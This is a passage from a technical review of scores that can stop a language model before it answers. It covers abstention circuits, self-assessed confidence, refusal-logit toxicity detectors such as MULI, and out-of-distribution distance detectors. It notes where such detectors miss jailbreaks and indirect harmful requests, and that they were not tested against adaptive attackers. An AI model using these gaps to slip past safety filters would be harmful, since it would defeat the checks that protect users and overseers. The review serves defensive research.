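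According to the researchers, the commitment-promoting components build up a preference for answering in the earlier layers, and the abstention-promoting ones appear later and are often too weak to reverse it. An average of 2.5 commitment-promoting components had appeared for every abstention-promoting one 70% of the way through the layers, though the ratio was below 1.5 in five of the ten models. Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting components cut missed stops from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised false stops from 32.0% to 41.5%, much as moving the threshold would.

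The names of the two groups can mislead, because the gates respond to whether a component adds more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not to whether it pushes towards answering. In a worked example in the paper, an "abstention-promoting" component pushes towards answering on both kinds of question, and harder on the unanswerable ones. When the researchers removed the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% of all decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way. This is the reverse of what the name suggests, and the researchers call it counterintuitive. Removing these components also lowered AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for the same number of random components. The claim that a few components account for much of the separation therefore seems better supported than the claim of early commitment and late correction.

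### A policy trained on the circuit

Adding up the contributions loses information. A margin of +1 can come from many small contributions towards answering, or from one very large one when most of the others are towards abstaining. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network on the separate contributions of the 16 to 64 circuit components, together with summaries such as their mean and maximum. The network estimates the probability that the question is answerable, and the system abstains if that probability is below a threshold chosen on held-out questions. The method needs only the prompt, so it can run before generation, but it requires access to the model's internals.

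On the test half of the data, this policy reached an AUROC of 0.864, against 0.782 for the plain margin. Its decisions were right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the margin with a threshold of zero. False stops fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Since half the questions were unanswerable, these figures imply that missed stops, where the model answers a question it should decline, fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%.

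Some of the gain may come from tuning the threshold, which was fixed at zero for the plain margin, but a control suggests that this isn't the main reason. A network of the same kind, trained on random components outside the circuit, was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the plain margin. A logistic regression, which uses only a weighted sum of the circuit's contributions, achieved 10.6 points of the 12.2-point gain.

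The improvement also varied by benchmark: about 22 points on KUQ, but only 8 on SQuAD 2.0 and 7 on MuSiQue. Answerable and unanswerable questions are probably easiest to tell apart by topic and wording in KUQ, and the comparison doesn't include a classifier that uses only the words of the question. Such a classifier would be worth testing here, because Wagner's reached 0.87 on a benchmark with the same weakness.

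Semantic entropy, with ten sampled answers per question, had a mean AUROC of only 0.53 in the same experiments, probably because a model's sampled answers can agree even when the question has no answer. The strongest competitor was HaMI, a detector that uses full hidden states from the tokens of a response. The policy, which runs before the model responds, had a higher AUROC than HaMI in 23 of the 30 cases.

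The researchers tested transfer by applying the trained policies unchanged to HotpotQA and SelfAware, neither of which they had used in training. They replaced HotpotQA's supporting passages with misleading ones. SelfAware asks questions with no definitive answer. They also repeated the whole procedure on two larger models, Gemma 27B and Qwen 35B. The policies beat the zero threshold in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, by 6.9 points on average, a little over half of the original gain. Most of the improvement came from SelfAware, where the policies were right 73% to 80% of the time. On HotpotQA, the plain margin was already right in 82% to 92% of cases.

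One KUQ question asks whether simple tools, shared data and more patient involvement could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis. Llama 3B had a margin of +7.94 on it. A single MLP contributed +8.27, and everything else together contributed −0.33, slightly favouring abstention. The policy put the probability that the question was answerable at 9% and abstained. This counts as correct because KUQ labels the question unanswerable, but the model's reply, that data sharing and patient engagement can help, is hardly a hallucination.

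The other example comes from SQuAD 2.0. A passage about a Scottish election mentions that many of Labour's key figures did not return to parliament, and the question asks whose key figures did return. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return, which corrects the false premise. The benchmark still counts this reply as a failure to abstain.

### Asking the model whether it can answer

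Instead of waiting for a telling word, a system can ask for one. Chen and colleagues put the user's question inside a prompt that tells the model to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer accurately. The model never gets to reply. The system reads the logits of the two words at the last position and computes

P(Yes) = exp(z(Yes)) / (exp(z(Yes)) + exp(z(No))).

Logits of 2 for "Yes" and 1 for "No" give 0.73. No other token enters the formula, so it doesn't matter if the model would really have opened with "Sure". The method adapts P(True), an earlier technique in which a model judges an answer that it has already proposed. (A trained relative, P(IK), belongs with the predictors.)

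P(Yes) uses only one of the prompt's N × L hidden states. Multiplying any of the others by the same output matrix also gives logits for "Yes" and "No", and therefore another P(Yes). On grade-school maths problems, Chen and colleagues found that the most informative hidden state in a Llama model was at layer 27 and an earlier position, and not at the very end. Their improved score, *Internal Confidence*, is a weighted average over layers and positions:

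IC = Σ w(n) w(l) P(Yes | layer l, position n).

The weights shrink with distance from the last layer and the last position, in proportion to exp(−αd²), where d is the distance and α is 1 in all the main experiments. By this formula, the last layer gets 72% of the weight, the one before it 27% and the rest about 1%, with the same split across positions. The four hidden states from the last two layers at the last two positions therefore get about 97% of the total weight.

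Chen and colleagues tested both scores on TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science questions) and GSM8K (the maths problems). The table gives the AUROC for separating questions the model answers correctly under greedy decoding from those it gets wrong.

| Model | Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.8B | P(Yes) | 0.649 | 0.613 | 0.533 |
| Phi 3.8B | Internal Confidence | 0.647 | 0.607 | 0.539 |
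| Llama 8B | P(Yes) | 0.554 | 0.584 | 0.526 |
| Llama 8B | Internal Confidence | 0.687 | 0.581 | 0.657 |
| Qwen 14B | P(Yes) | 0.678 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| Qwen 14B | Internal Confidence | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.668 |

These results are weak, since the best AUROC is 0.72 and the worst are barely above chance. Averaging helps the two larger models on trivia and maths, does not help Phi, and makes little difference on science questions for any model.

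P(Yes) is also unreliable as a probability. For Qwen on TriviaQA, it differed from the actual share of correct answers by 30 percentage points on average, and Internal Confidence differed by 27. So a developer can't set a threshold of 0.8 and expect 80% of the answers that score close to it to be right.

Chen and colleagues also tested a score that adds up how improbable the prompt's tokens are, without asking the model about its ability. On GSM8K maths problems it reached 0.636 for Phi, 0.661 for Llama and 0.664 for Qwen, which is much better than Internal Confidence for Phi and about equal for the other two. The sum grows with every token, so it may reflect little more than longer maths problems being harder. On trivia, where length is presumably a weaker sign of difficulty, it did worse than Internal Confidence for all three models.

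Letting the model answer first gives better results on factual questions. With Qwen on TriviaQA, the probability that the model assigned to its complete answer had an AUROC of 0.769, against 0.719 for Internal Confidence, but took 2.5 seconds per question to compute instead of 0.2. On SciQ the AUROC gap was wider, 0.703 against 0.626. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Internal Confidence performs worse than methods that use the model's answer, and suggest it mainly as a low-compute way to decide when to retrieve documents or call a larger model.

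TruthfulQA is a harder benchmark, made up of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Plain P(Yes) did worse than chance on it, with an AUROC of 0.396 for Phi and 0.433 for Llama. Both models tended to have a higher P(Yes) on the questions they got wrong, which would make sense if they had learned the misconceptions. A stop based on P(Yes) would therefore tend to block questions the models answer correctly and let through those they get wrong.

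Internal Confidence reached 0.564 and 0.632 on the same benchmark only after Chen and colleagues used 100 labelled questions to move the centre of the average to layer 9 in Phi and layer 7 in Llama. With its default settings, the score needs no labelled data, which is one of its advantages. Those settings gave 0.612 for Phi and 0.556 for Llama on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

### Refusal words as a detector of harmful requests

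Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and refusals tend to begin with the same few words. Even when a model is about to comply with a harmful request, the logits of those words may be higher than usual. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses this pattern to build a detector called MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection). MULI was tested on models from that time, but it remains a clear example of a detector that reads only the first-token logits.

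Hu and colleagues first sampled 100 responses from a Llama 2 model to each of 100 harmless and 100 toxic prompts, and counted the refusals. This method was slow and failed at low false-alarm rates. With the false-alarm rate limited to 1%, it caught none of the toxic prompts, because the model refused some harmless prompts all 100 times and no toxic prompt could score higher. Logits have no such maximum, and at the same limit the logit of "I" alone caught 31% of the toxic prompts and the logit of "Cannot" caught 13%.

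MULI replaces the hand-picked word with a weighted sum over the whole vocabulary:

s(x) = b + Σ w(v) f(v),

where f(v) is the log-odds of token v, log(p(v) / (1 − p(v))), rescaled to have the same mean and spread for every token. Labelled prompts determine the weights w(v) and the constant b. The training procedure, *sparse logistic regression*, minimises the classification loss plus λ Σ |w(v)|. This penalty drives most weights to nearly zero, so the training picks the useful tokens by itself.

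The choice of f matters because the refusal words usually have tiny probabilities. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, MULI caught 0.3% of toxic prompts with raw probabilities in place of log-odds, 42.5% with log-probabilities, and 45.0% with raw logits. The overall level of the logits therefore added little here.

The main test used ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real conversations with AI systems. Hu and colleagues trained MULI on 5,082 of them and tested it on 4,721 harmless and 362 toxic ones. They compared it with LlamaGuard, a separate language model fine-tuned to flag unsafe prompts, and with OpenAI's moderation service. The table shows the share of toxic prompts each detected.

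| Detector | At 1% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MULI | 81.22% | 42.54% |
| LlamaGuard | 49.72% | 5.25% |
| OpenAI moderation | 38.95% | 6.08% |

If 100 of 10,000 prompts are toxic and the threshold is set to block 0.1% of harmless prompts, MULI catches about 43 toxic prompts and blocks about 10 harmless ones, so roughly four in five of the prompts it blocks are toxic. At the same setting, LlamaGuard catches 5 toxic prompts and also blocks about 10 harmless ones.

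The 0.1% limit allows only four false alarms among the 4,721 harmless prompts, so the threshold depends on a handful of borderline cases. The harmless prompts that scored highest included "Tell me something risque", and relabelling a few like it could change the result considerably. MULI also had an advantage over its competitors because it had trained on prompts from the same collection.

Its cross-dataset results give a fairer comparison. Hu and colleagues built a second detector from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations. They tested each detector on the other's data and both on an evaluation set published by OpenAI. The figures are again the share detected at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

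| Detector | ToxicChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | OpenAI's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULI trained on ToxicChat | 42.54% | 31.31% | 24.90% |
| MULI trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M | 33.43% | 66.85% | 25.86% |
| LlamaGuard | 5.25% | 7.29% | 14.56% |
| OpenAI moderation | 6.08% | 63.74% | 15.13% |

MULI's detection rate on LMSYS-Chat-1M falls by more than half when it is trained on ToxicChat, to well below that of OpenAI's service. MULI still leads in every other test on unfamiliar data. Its lead on OpenAI's set is much smaller than in the headline comparison, and nearly disappears at a 1% false alarm rate, where the two versions of MULI detect 37% to 41% and LlamaGuard detects 35%.

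MULI depends on how well the underlying model has learned to refuse. At the 0.1% setting, it caught 46% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat when built on Llama 2 13B, 29% with Llama 3 8B, and 9% with GPT-2, a 2019 model with no refusal training. Detection was generally higher with models that resisted a larger share of human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. Detection also fell when the model's weights were compressed to save memory, a common step before deployment. With Llama 2 7B, it fell from 44% to 18%.

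Still, GPT-2's 9% is higher than LlamaGuard's 5%, so a model that never learned to refuse can beat a purpose-built classifier if someone trains the weights on similar prompts. Part of MULI's lead must come from the training data. The learned weights also suggest this. "Unable" and "Cannot" got some of the largest weights towards toxicity, as expected, but "Sorry" ranked much lower.

The toxic prompts that MULI missed were often long texts containing a little harmful content, or indirect requests such as one for "Walter whites recipe", which alludes to the drug-making chemist in a television series. Hu and colleagues did not test MULI against attackers who craft prompts to evade it or who fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. They suggest running MULI on a separate, intact model in such cases, which requires an extra pass.

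Work later in 2024 moved from the logits to the hidden states they are computed from. *Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ToxicDetector, which uses a language model to describe the aim of each known toxic prompt in one sentence. At each layer, ToxicDetector compares the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt with the hidden states of these descriptions and keeps the closest match. It then passes the results from all layers to a small neural network. The idea is that a jailbreak changes the wording of a request but not its aim.

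ToxicDetector classified 96.39% of prompts correctly on the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark and falsely flagged 2.00% of the harmless ones. That false-alarm rate is twenty times the 0.1% limit in MULI's headline result. In a service where 9,900 of every 10,000 prompts are harmless, ToxicDetector would block 198 of the harmless ones at that rate.

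## Detectors that measure distance from familiar inputs

MULI and ToxicDetector learn from examples of bad prompts, whereas an out-of-distribution detector can work with good ones alone. It describes where a reference set of familiar prompts lies in the model's internal representation, and a new prompt's distance from that region counts as a reason to stop the model.

### From a set of prompts to a distance

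The developer first runs the reference prompts through the model and reduces each one to a single vector, its *embedding*. This is usually the average of the hidden states across all positions in one layer, or the hidden state at the last position. The developer then fits a simple description of the embeddings. When a new prompt arrives, the system computes one of four scores from the prompt's embedding z.

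The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the mean μ of the reference embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. In its squared form,

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

If the directions vary independently, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean in each direction, squared and added up.

The *relative Mahalanobis distance* subtracts the distance to a broad background set, such as a sample of web pages, with its own mean and covariance:

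RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z).

The *nearest-neighbour distance* doesn't use a mean. It is the distance to the k-th closest reference embedding z₍k₎:

d_k(z) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖.

The fourth option is a *two-class classifier* trained to distinguish reference embeddings from background ones. Its score, g(z) = b + w·z, is a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of z, and is high for prompts that resemble the background. The relative distance (RMD) has the same form if the two sets have the same covariance, because its squared terms then cancel.

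The Mahalanobis distance needs a fairly large reference set. If the embeddings have 4,096 entries, Σ has no inverse unless the set contains more than 4,096 prompts. With fewer, the developer has to add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ or shorten the embeddings. The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem, but the system has to store the reference embeddings and search them for every prompt.

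### How the background can change the verdict

Suppose an embedding has only two entries. The first reflects a text's length, and the second reflects how much it reads like general web prose. The reference set consists of news articles, whose embeddings have a mean of (0, 0) and a variance of 1 in both directions. The embeddings of the background pages have a mean of (0, 4). Their variance is 9 in the first direction, because web pages vary widely in length, and 1 in the second.

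| Input | Embedding | MD | MD₀ | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very long news article | (3, 0) | 9 | 17 | −8 |
| Recipe of average length | (0, 2.5) | 6.25 | 2.25 | 4 |

With a threshold of 8 on the plain distance, the system blocks the long news article and accepts the recipe. With a threshold of 0 on the relative distance, it does the reverse. The article is unusual for news only in its length, which varies a lot on the web, and it is far from a typical web page in the other direction. The recipe is closer to the news articles than the long article is, but it is even closer to the background.

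Zero is a natural threshold but only an approximate one. If each set follows a Gaussian distribution, an input is equally probable under both when its score equals the difference between the logarithms of the two covariance determinants, which is log 9 = 2.2 in this example. This difference can be large with thousands of dimensions, so it is safer to choose the threshold from data.

### A summariser and a translator

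In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested these scores on two models that are small by today's standards. The first was PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC news articles. Its *encoder* reads the whole document, and its *decoder* then writes the summary. The input scores use the average of the encoder's final hidden states, so they are available before generation. The output scores use the decoder's hidden states and need the finished summary, as does *perplexity*, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own output.

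The reference set was 10,000 BBC articles, and the background came from C4, a large collection of web pages. The table gives the AUROC for separating BBC articles from five other kinds of text.

| Score | Before generation? | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit stories | Forum threads | Casual chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input MD | yes | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input RMD | yes | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
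| Input classifier | yes | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Output MD | no | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output RMD | no | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Output classifier | no | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Perplexity | no | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |

Reddit stories and chats are so unlike BBC news that even the plain distance detects them almost perfectly. News from other publishers is harder to detect. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity did worse than chance, meaning the model tended to assign higher probability to its summaries of these articles than to its summaries of BBC ones. This may be partly because the model often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that can easily get a high probability.

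The classifier's high result of 0.997 on the same articles may reflect its ability to recognise BBC articles rather than to measure unfamiliarity. Its scores for other publishers' news largely overlapped with its scores for Reddit stories and chats, whereas the relative distance placed other news between BBC articles and chats. The relative distance would therefore be more useful to a developer who is happy to summarise CNN articles but not chat logs.

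The second model translated English sentences into French. Ren and colleagues used 100,000 sentences from the model's training data as the reference set and the same number from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web text, as the background. They also tested three news-related sets from the same source as the training data, and the table includes one of them.

| Score | News 2014 | Law | Medical | Koran | IT | Subtitles | Reddit comments |
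|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input MD | 0.534 | 0.511 | 0.704 | 0.737 | 0.828 | 0.900 | 0.668 |
| Input RMD | 0.798 | 0.389 | 0.840 | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.969 | 0.943 |
| Input classifier | 0.864 | 0.485 | 0.813 | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.963 |
| Output RMD | 0.786 | 0.355 | 0.845 | 0.939 | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.922 |
| Perplexity | 0.570 | 0.392 | 0.363 | 0.657 | 0.343 | 0.359 | 0.633 |

All the scores failed on legal text, and the relative distance ranked legal sentences as more familiar than the model's own test data. Ren and colleagues compared vocabularies and found that 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal set also appeared in the familiar data, the highest share of any test set. When they also counted phrases of up to four words, law had the second-highest overlap. They suggest this resemblance contributed to the failure. It explains a result near 0.5 better than one of 0.389,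 because resembling the familiar data shouldn't make a sentence look more familiar than the familiar data itself.

The input scores did better than the output scores on most translation sets. In summarisation, the output scores did better with the plain distance, and with the relative distance on news from other publishers. Ren and colleagues think the output is more informative in summarisation because a bad summary looks very different from a proper one, for example because it repeats itself.

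### Unfamiliar inputs and bad answers

The legal sentences were among those the model translated best, so a detector that flagged them would have made the system worse, even though it would have scored higher in the table.

Ren and colleagues also measured how well each score predicts output quality. Crowd workers rated the summaries from 1 to 5, and the automatic metric BLEURT rated the translations. The figures below are Kendall rank correlations, with signs set so that a positive value means the score predicts quality in the right direction. A value of 1 means the score puts every pair of outputs in the right order, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

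| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, mixed sources | Translations, familiar only | Translations, mixed sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input RMD | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Perplexity and input RMD | 0.186 | 0.358 | 0.321 | 0.361 |
| Perplexity and output RMD | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |
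| Regression on all three | 0.235 | 0.422 | 0.318 | 0.352 |

Only the scores in the first row exist before generation. Among BBC articles, input distance is almost useless for predicting a bad summary. Its correlation of 0.015 means that, ignoring ties, it orders about 51% of pairs correctly. On mixed sources it orders about 67% correctly, probably because the distance reflects which source an article comes from, and the model summarises some sources much worse than others. Input distance is therefore of little use in a system that receives only one kind of prompt.

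Unlike input distance, perplexity predicts quality fairly well on familiar inputs, but its correlation with the ratings falls to 0.068 on casual chats. Combining the two scores gives the best results on mixed data. The simpler combination converts each score to a percentile rank and adds the two. A system that stops the model before it generates anything can't use these combinations, because perplexity is computed from the output. For translation on mixed data, input distance alone reaches a correlation of 0.195, compared with 0.361 when combined with perplexity.

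*RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) studies translation systems that receive text in a closely related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish, or from an unfamiliar field such as medicine. It found that detectors may remove inputs that the model translates well and keep inputs that it translates badly, which lowers the average quality. The paper recommends judging a detector by the quality of the remaining translations as well as by how many unfamiliar inputs it catches. Its own scores do better on translation quality, but they average the model's next-token probabilities over a generated answer, so they can't be used to stop the model before it answers.

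*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats detecting wrong answers as a form of OOD detection, and reports better results than a range of baselines on reasoning tasks. Its detector scores the prompt and the response together. A familiar question can still lead to an unusual response, so these results don't show that an unusual prompt is a sign of a wrong answer.

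### One region or several

The Mahalanobis distance describes the reference set with a single mean and covariance, which assumes the embeddings form a single cluster. Darrin and colleagues argue that this assumption is false for text generation. In classification, a developer can fit a separate mean for each class, which is known to work better, but a text generator has no obvious classes.

Measuring distance from the overall mean can give misleading results when the reference prompts form separate clusters. Suppose half the prompts are about cooking, with embeddings around (−5, 0), and half are about tax, around (5, 0), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. The overall mean is (0, 0), and the overall variance is 26 in the first direction and 1 in the second. A prompt at (0, 0) has a distance of zero, the most familiar score possible, even though there are hardly any reference prompts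 near it. An ordinary tax question at (5, 1) is rated less familiar, with a squared distance of 25/26 + 1, or about 2.

One solution is to compute a separate mean for each group of prompts. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a safety filter that computes one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, with a shared covariance matrix, and uses the smaller of the two distances. With separate means for cooking and tax, the squared distance becomes 25 for the prompt at (0, 0) and 1 for the tax question. The method requires group labels, and it measures only whether a prompt resembles something in the training set, so a prompt that closely matches known unsafe ones counts as familiar.

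The nearest-neighbour distance doesn't require sorting familiar inputs into groups, so it should do well if the main problem is that those inputs form several clouds. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of the experiment on BBC summaries, leaving out the forum threads because that dataset has been retracted. On input embeddings, the nearest-neighbour distance did worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance, with a mean AUROC of 0.804 against 0.884 across four kinds of unfamiliar text. On output embeddings it did slightly better, at 0.885 against 0.860. News from a single broadcaster may be closer to one cloud than a general assistant's prompts are, so multiple clouds could still be a bigger problem for such an assistant.

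Hofmann and colleagues blame a different step, the averaging of hidden states across positions. For example, if the two tokens of a familiar text have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those of an unfamiliar text have (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both texts average to (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the average can separate them.

AP-OOD replaces the plain average with several weighted ones. Each has a learned vector w, and a token with vector z gets a weight proportional to exp(β w·z), where β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens whose vectors point in the same direction as w. The method takes the dot product of each weighted average with its w and compares the result with the same calculation over the reference set. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar text above gives 1.93 and the unfamiliar one gives 0. If β is 0, all tokens count equally, and if there are also as many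 vectors as dimensions, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance. Training needs only reference texts.

The table gives each method's FPR95 on input embeddings, in per cent, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar texts.

| Method | CNN/Daily Mail | Mean of four summarisation sets | Mean of eight translation sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 92.2 | 39.7 | 80.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 99.4 | 60.6 | 80.3 |
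| AP-OOD | 12.9 | 4.7 | 75.3 |

For summaries, AP-OOD is a big improvement over the Mahalanobis distance, which lets through 92% of the articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. AP-OOD makes little difference in translation, where it still accepts three quarters of unfamiliar sentences. A single sentence probably gives any detector less information than a whole article does.

### When unfamiliar inputs look more familiar

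A score can also consistently rate unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than inputs like the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models that assign a likelihood to an image. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to photographs of the kind they had been trained on.

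A distance score can fail in the same way, because the average squared distance of a group of prompts has two parts:

average MD = squared distance of the group's centre from μ + spread of the group around its own centre.

A group's average squared distance is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread around that centre, both scaled by the reference covariance. If embeddings have 1,000 dimensions, the reference prompts have an average squared distance of 1,000, all of it from spread. Suppose a group of unfamiliar prompts has its centre at a squared distance of 100 but only half the variance in each direction. Its average is 100 + 500 = 600. Although the group is off-centre, nearly all its members look more familiar than a typical reference prompt.

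*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) reports this pattern in language models. The main tests reduced each text to nine numbers that describe how its representation changes across the layers of a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. The detector measured each text's Mahalanobis distance from a reference set of normal texts and treated a larger distance as a sign that the text was abnormal. For comparison, Saghir trained a linear classifier on the same nine numbers, using labelled examples of normal and abnormal texts. The AUROCs below come from held-out texts of similar length.

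| Texts to detect | Distance | Labelled classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts (ToxicChat) | 0.457 | 0.656 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.444 | 0.644 |
| Ironic tweets | 0.435 | 0.614 |

The classifier beats chance, so the nine numbers contain some information about each category, but the distance tends to rank abnormal texts as slightly closer to familiar inputs than normal texts. In all three categories, the abnormal texts had a more distant centre and a smaller spread. The reversal is less certain for toxic prompts than for the other two categories, because its confidence interval on these held-out texts includes 0.5, the chance level. A separate test on toxic comments from news sites also showed a reversal, with a score of 0.467.

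To check that the spread was responsible, Saghir moved the abnormal embeddings away from their own centre until they varied as much as the normal ones. The AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic prompts and from 0.444 to 0.545 for hateful tweets. Spam messages vary more than normal ones, so matching the spread meant moving their embeddings closer together, and the AUROC fell from 0.742 to 0.636. The adjustment isn't practical because it requires knowing which texts are abnormal. A developer with some labelled texts could instead reverse the sign of the score, but this gives an AUROC of only 0.543 for toxic prompts, well below the classifier's.

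Text length can also make a detector look better than it is. Saghir tested another score, adapted from a method for generated answers, which had an AUROC of 0.919 for spam and 0.836 for jailbreaks. Among texts of similar length, its AUROC fell to 0.530 for spam and 0.455 for jailbreaks, while the Mahalanobis distance still reached 0.848 and 0.850.

The reversals are not universal. In ten further tests, the distance did better than chance in five, and the other five were inconclusive. It did best on DBpedia, which contains encyclopedia entries on different subjects (0.792), and was at chance on film reviews (0.507). Distance may be better at detecting a change of subject than a change of tone or intent. All these models had at most 4 billion parameters, and nine summary numbers are a much cruder representation than a full hidden state.

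### What familiar examples cannot teach

A better score may not exist for every case. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues asked whether a procedure that trains only on familiar examples can guarantee that, with enough examples, its error will get as close as desired to the lowest error the chosen family of detectors can achieve, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

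"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that no procedure trained only on familiar inputs can be guaranteed to approach the best detector in a family if the familiar and unfamiliar inputs can follow any distributions, unless the family contains only one way to divide inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. For example, suppose the familiar inputs are trivia questions. The unfamiliar ones might be contracts, or they might be trivia questions with a subtle twist. The training data are the same in both cases, so the procedure produces the same detector, but the second case needs a much stricter one.

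The result still holds when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, if the family of detectors can reject any given input, can accept an unlimited number of inputs, and has a finite *VC dimension*, a measure of how complicated its boundaries can be. Mahalanobis detectors meet all three conditions if an embedding can be any vector.

Fang and colleagues also identified cases in which a guarantee is possible. In one, the set of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, and the family of detectors includes almost every way to divide the inputs. Prompts below a maximum length are finite in number, but there are far too many for this result to help in practice.

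The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every case, but a detector can still work well on a particular one, as the 0.999 on casual chats shows. Background data help by providing examples of what unfamiliar inputs might look like, which the theorem's setting does not include. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on choosing these data well, because a boundary learned from one kind of unfamiliar text may be in the wrong place for another. They also doubt that results on a few test sets show much about how a detector will perform on the many kinds of input nobody has tested.

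### Models trained on much of the web

BBC news is a clear reference set for a model fine-tuned on BBC news. But a general-purpose model was trained on news, recipes, contracts and chats, so it is hard to say which inputs would be unfamiliar. Hofmann and colleagues add that this is also difficult because developers keep their training data secret and train models in several phases, each with different data.

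Saghir defines unfamiliarity relative to the service instead of the model. A company that runs an assistant for tenants can use past tenancy questions as its reference set, and a question about income tax is then OOD even if the model was trained on hundreds of tax guides. This makes the detector well defined, but a high score becomes weaker evidence that the answer will be bad.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tried to measure what is unfamiliar to the model itself. They started with a toy model of 25 million parameters, trained only on simple children's stories with practically no typos. They then added one typo to each of a chosen share of the words in a story, which made the story OOD for the model.

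Their score relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a hidden state h as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. It computes feature strengths f = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and reconstructs the hidden state as Df. The score is

F(h) = ‖h − Df‖² / s + Σ f_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i),

where s is the median reconstruction error on the training data and p_i is how often feature i is active there. The first term is high when the dictionary can't reproduce the hidden state. The second is high when rare features are active: a feature that is active 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6, and one that is active half the time has a weight of 0. Suresh and colleagues call F an energy score, but it has nothing to do with the energy of the logits. It needs only the prompt, so a system can compute it before generation.

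The table shows the AUROC for separating clean stories from stories with typos.

| Score | 20% of words with typos | 80% of words with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |

The new score's lead over the Mahalanobis distance is modest for a method that requires training an autoencoder. Both do much better than entropy. At 20% typos, the three scores were almost uncorrelated, so combining them might work better than using any one alone. These figures come from linear classifiers trained on each score with labelled stories, so the labels determined whether high or low scores counted as unfamiliar. A developer without labels has to guess, and Saghir's results show that the guess can be wrong.

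The toy model was also sensitive to style. Its average score was 528 on the training stories, 558 on modern poetry and 600 on Shakespeare.

Scores for clean stories and stories with typos overlapped more in Llama 3.1 8B than in the toy model. Clean stories averaged 772, and stories with typos in 80% of words averaged 859. Suresh and colleagues attribute the overlap to Llama's training data, which probably contained many typos.

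Typos in 5% of the words of each question still cut Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%, and then to 68.8% when 75% of the words had typos, so it lost more accuracy from the first 5% than from the next 70%. In the toy model, the number of active features rose almost in proportion to the number of typos. If the same is true of larger models, a threshold on that number would miss many lightly corrupted questions, where most of the accuracy is lost.

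Suresh and colleagues also applied the idea to 9,938 jailbreak prompts. At the last token of the prompt, successful jailbreaks activated more features in Llama than unsuccessful ones. A detector based only on the number of extra features correctly classified 67% of the successful jailbreaks and 68% of the unsuccessful ones. If it were used to stop the model before it answered, it would miss about a third of the jailbreaks that get past the model's own refusals.

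## Predictors trained on the prompt

A distance score measures how unusual a prompt is, but an unusual prompt may still get a good answer. A developer who has prompts labeled by the outcome that matters, such as whether the answer was right, can train a small model to predict that outcome directly. The prediction needs only the prompt, so it can serve as a stop score.

### What the predictor learns from

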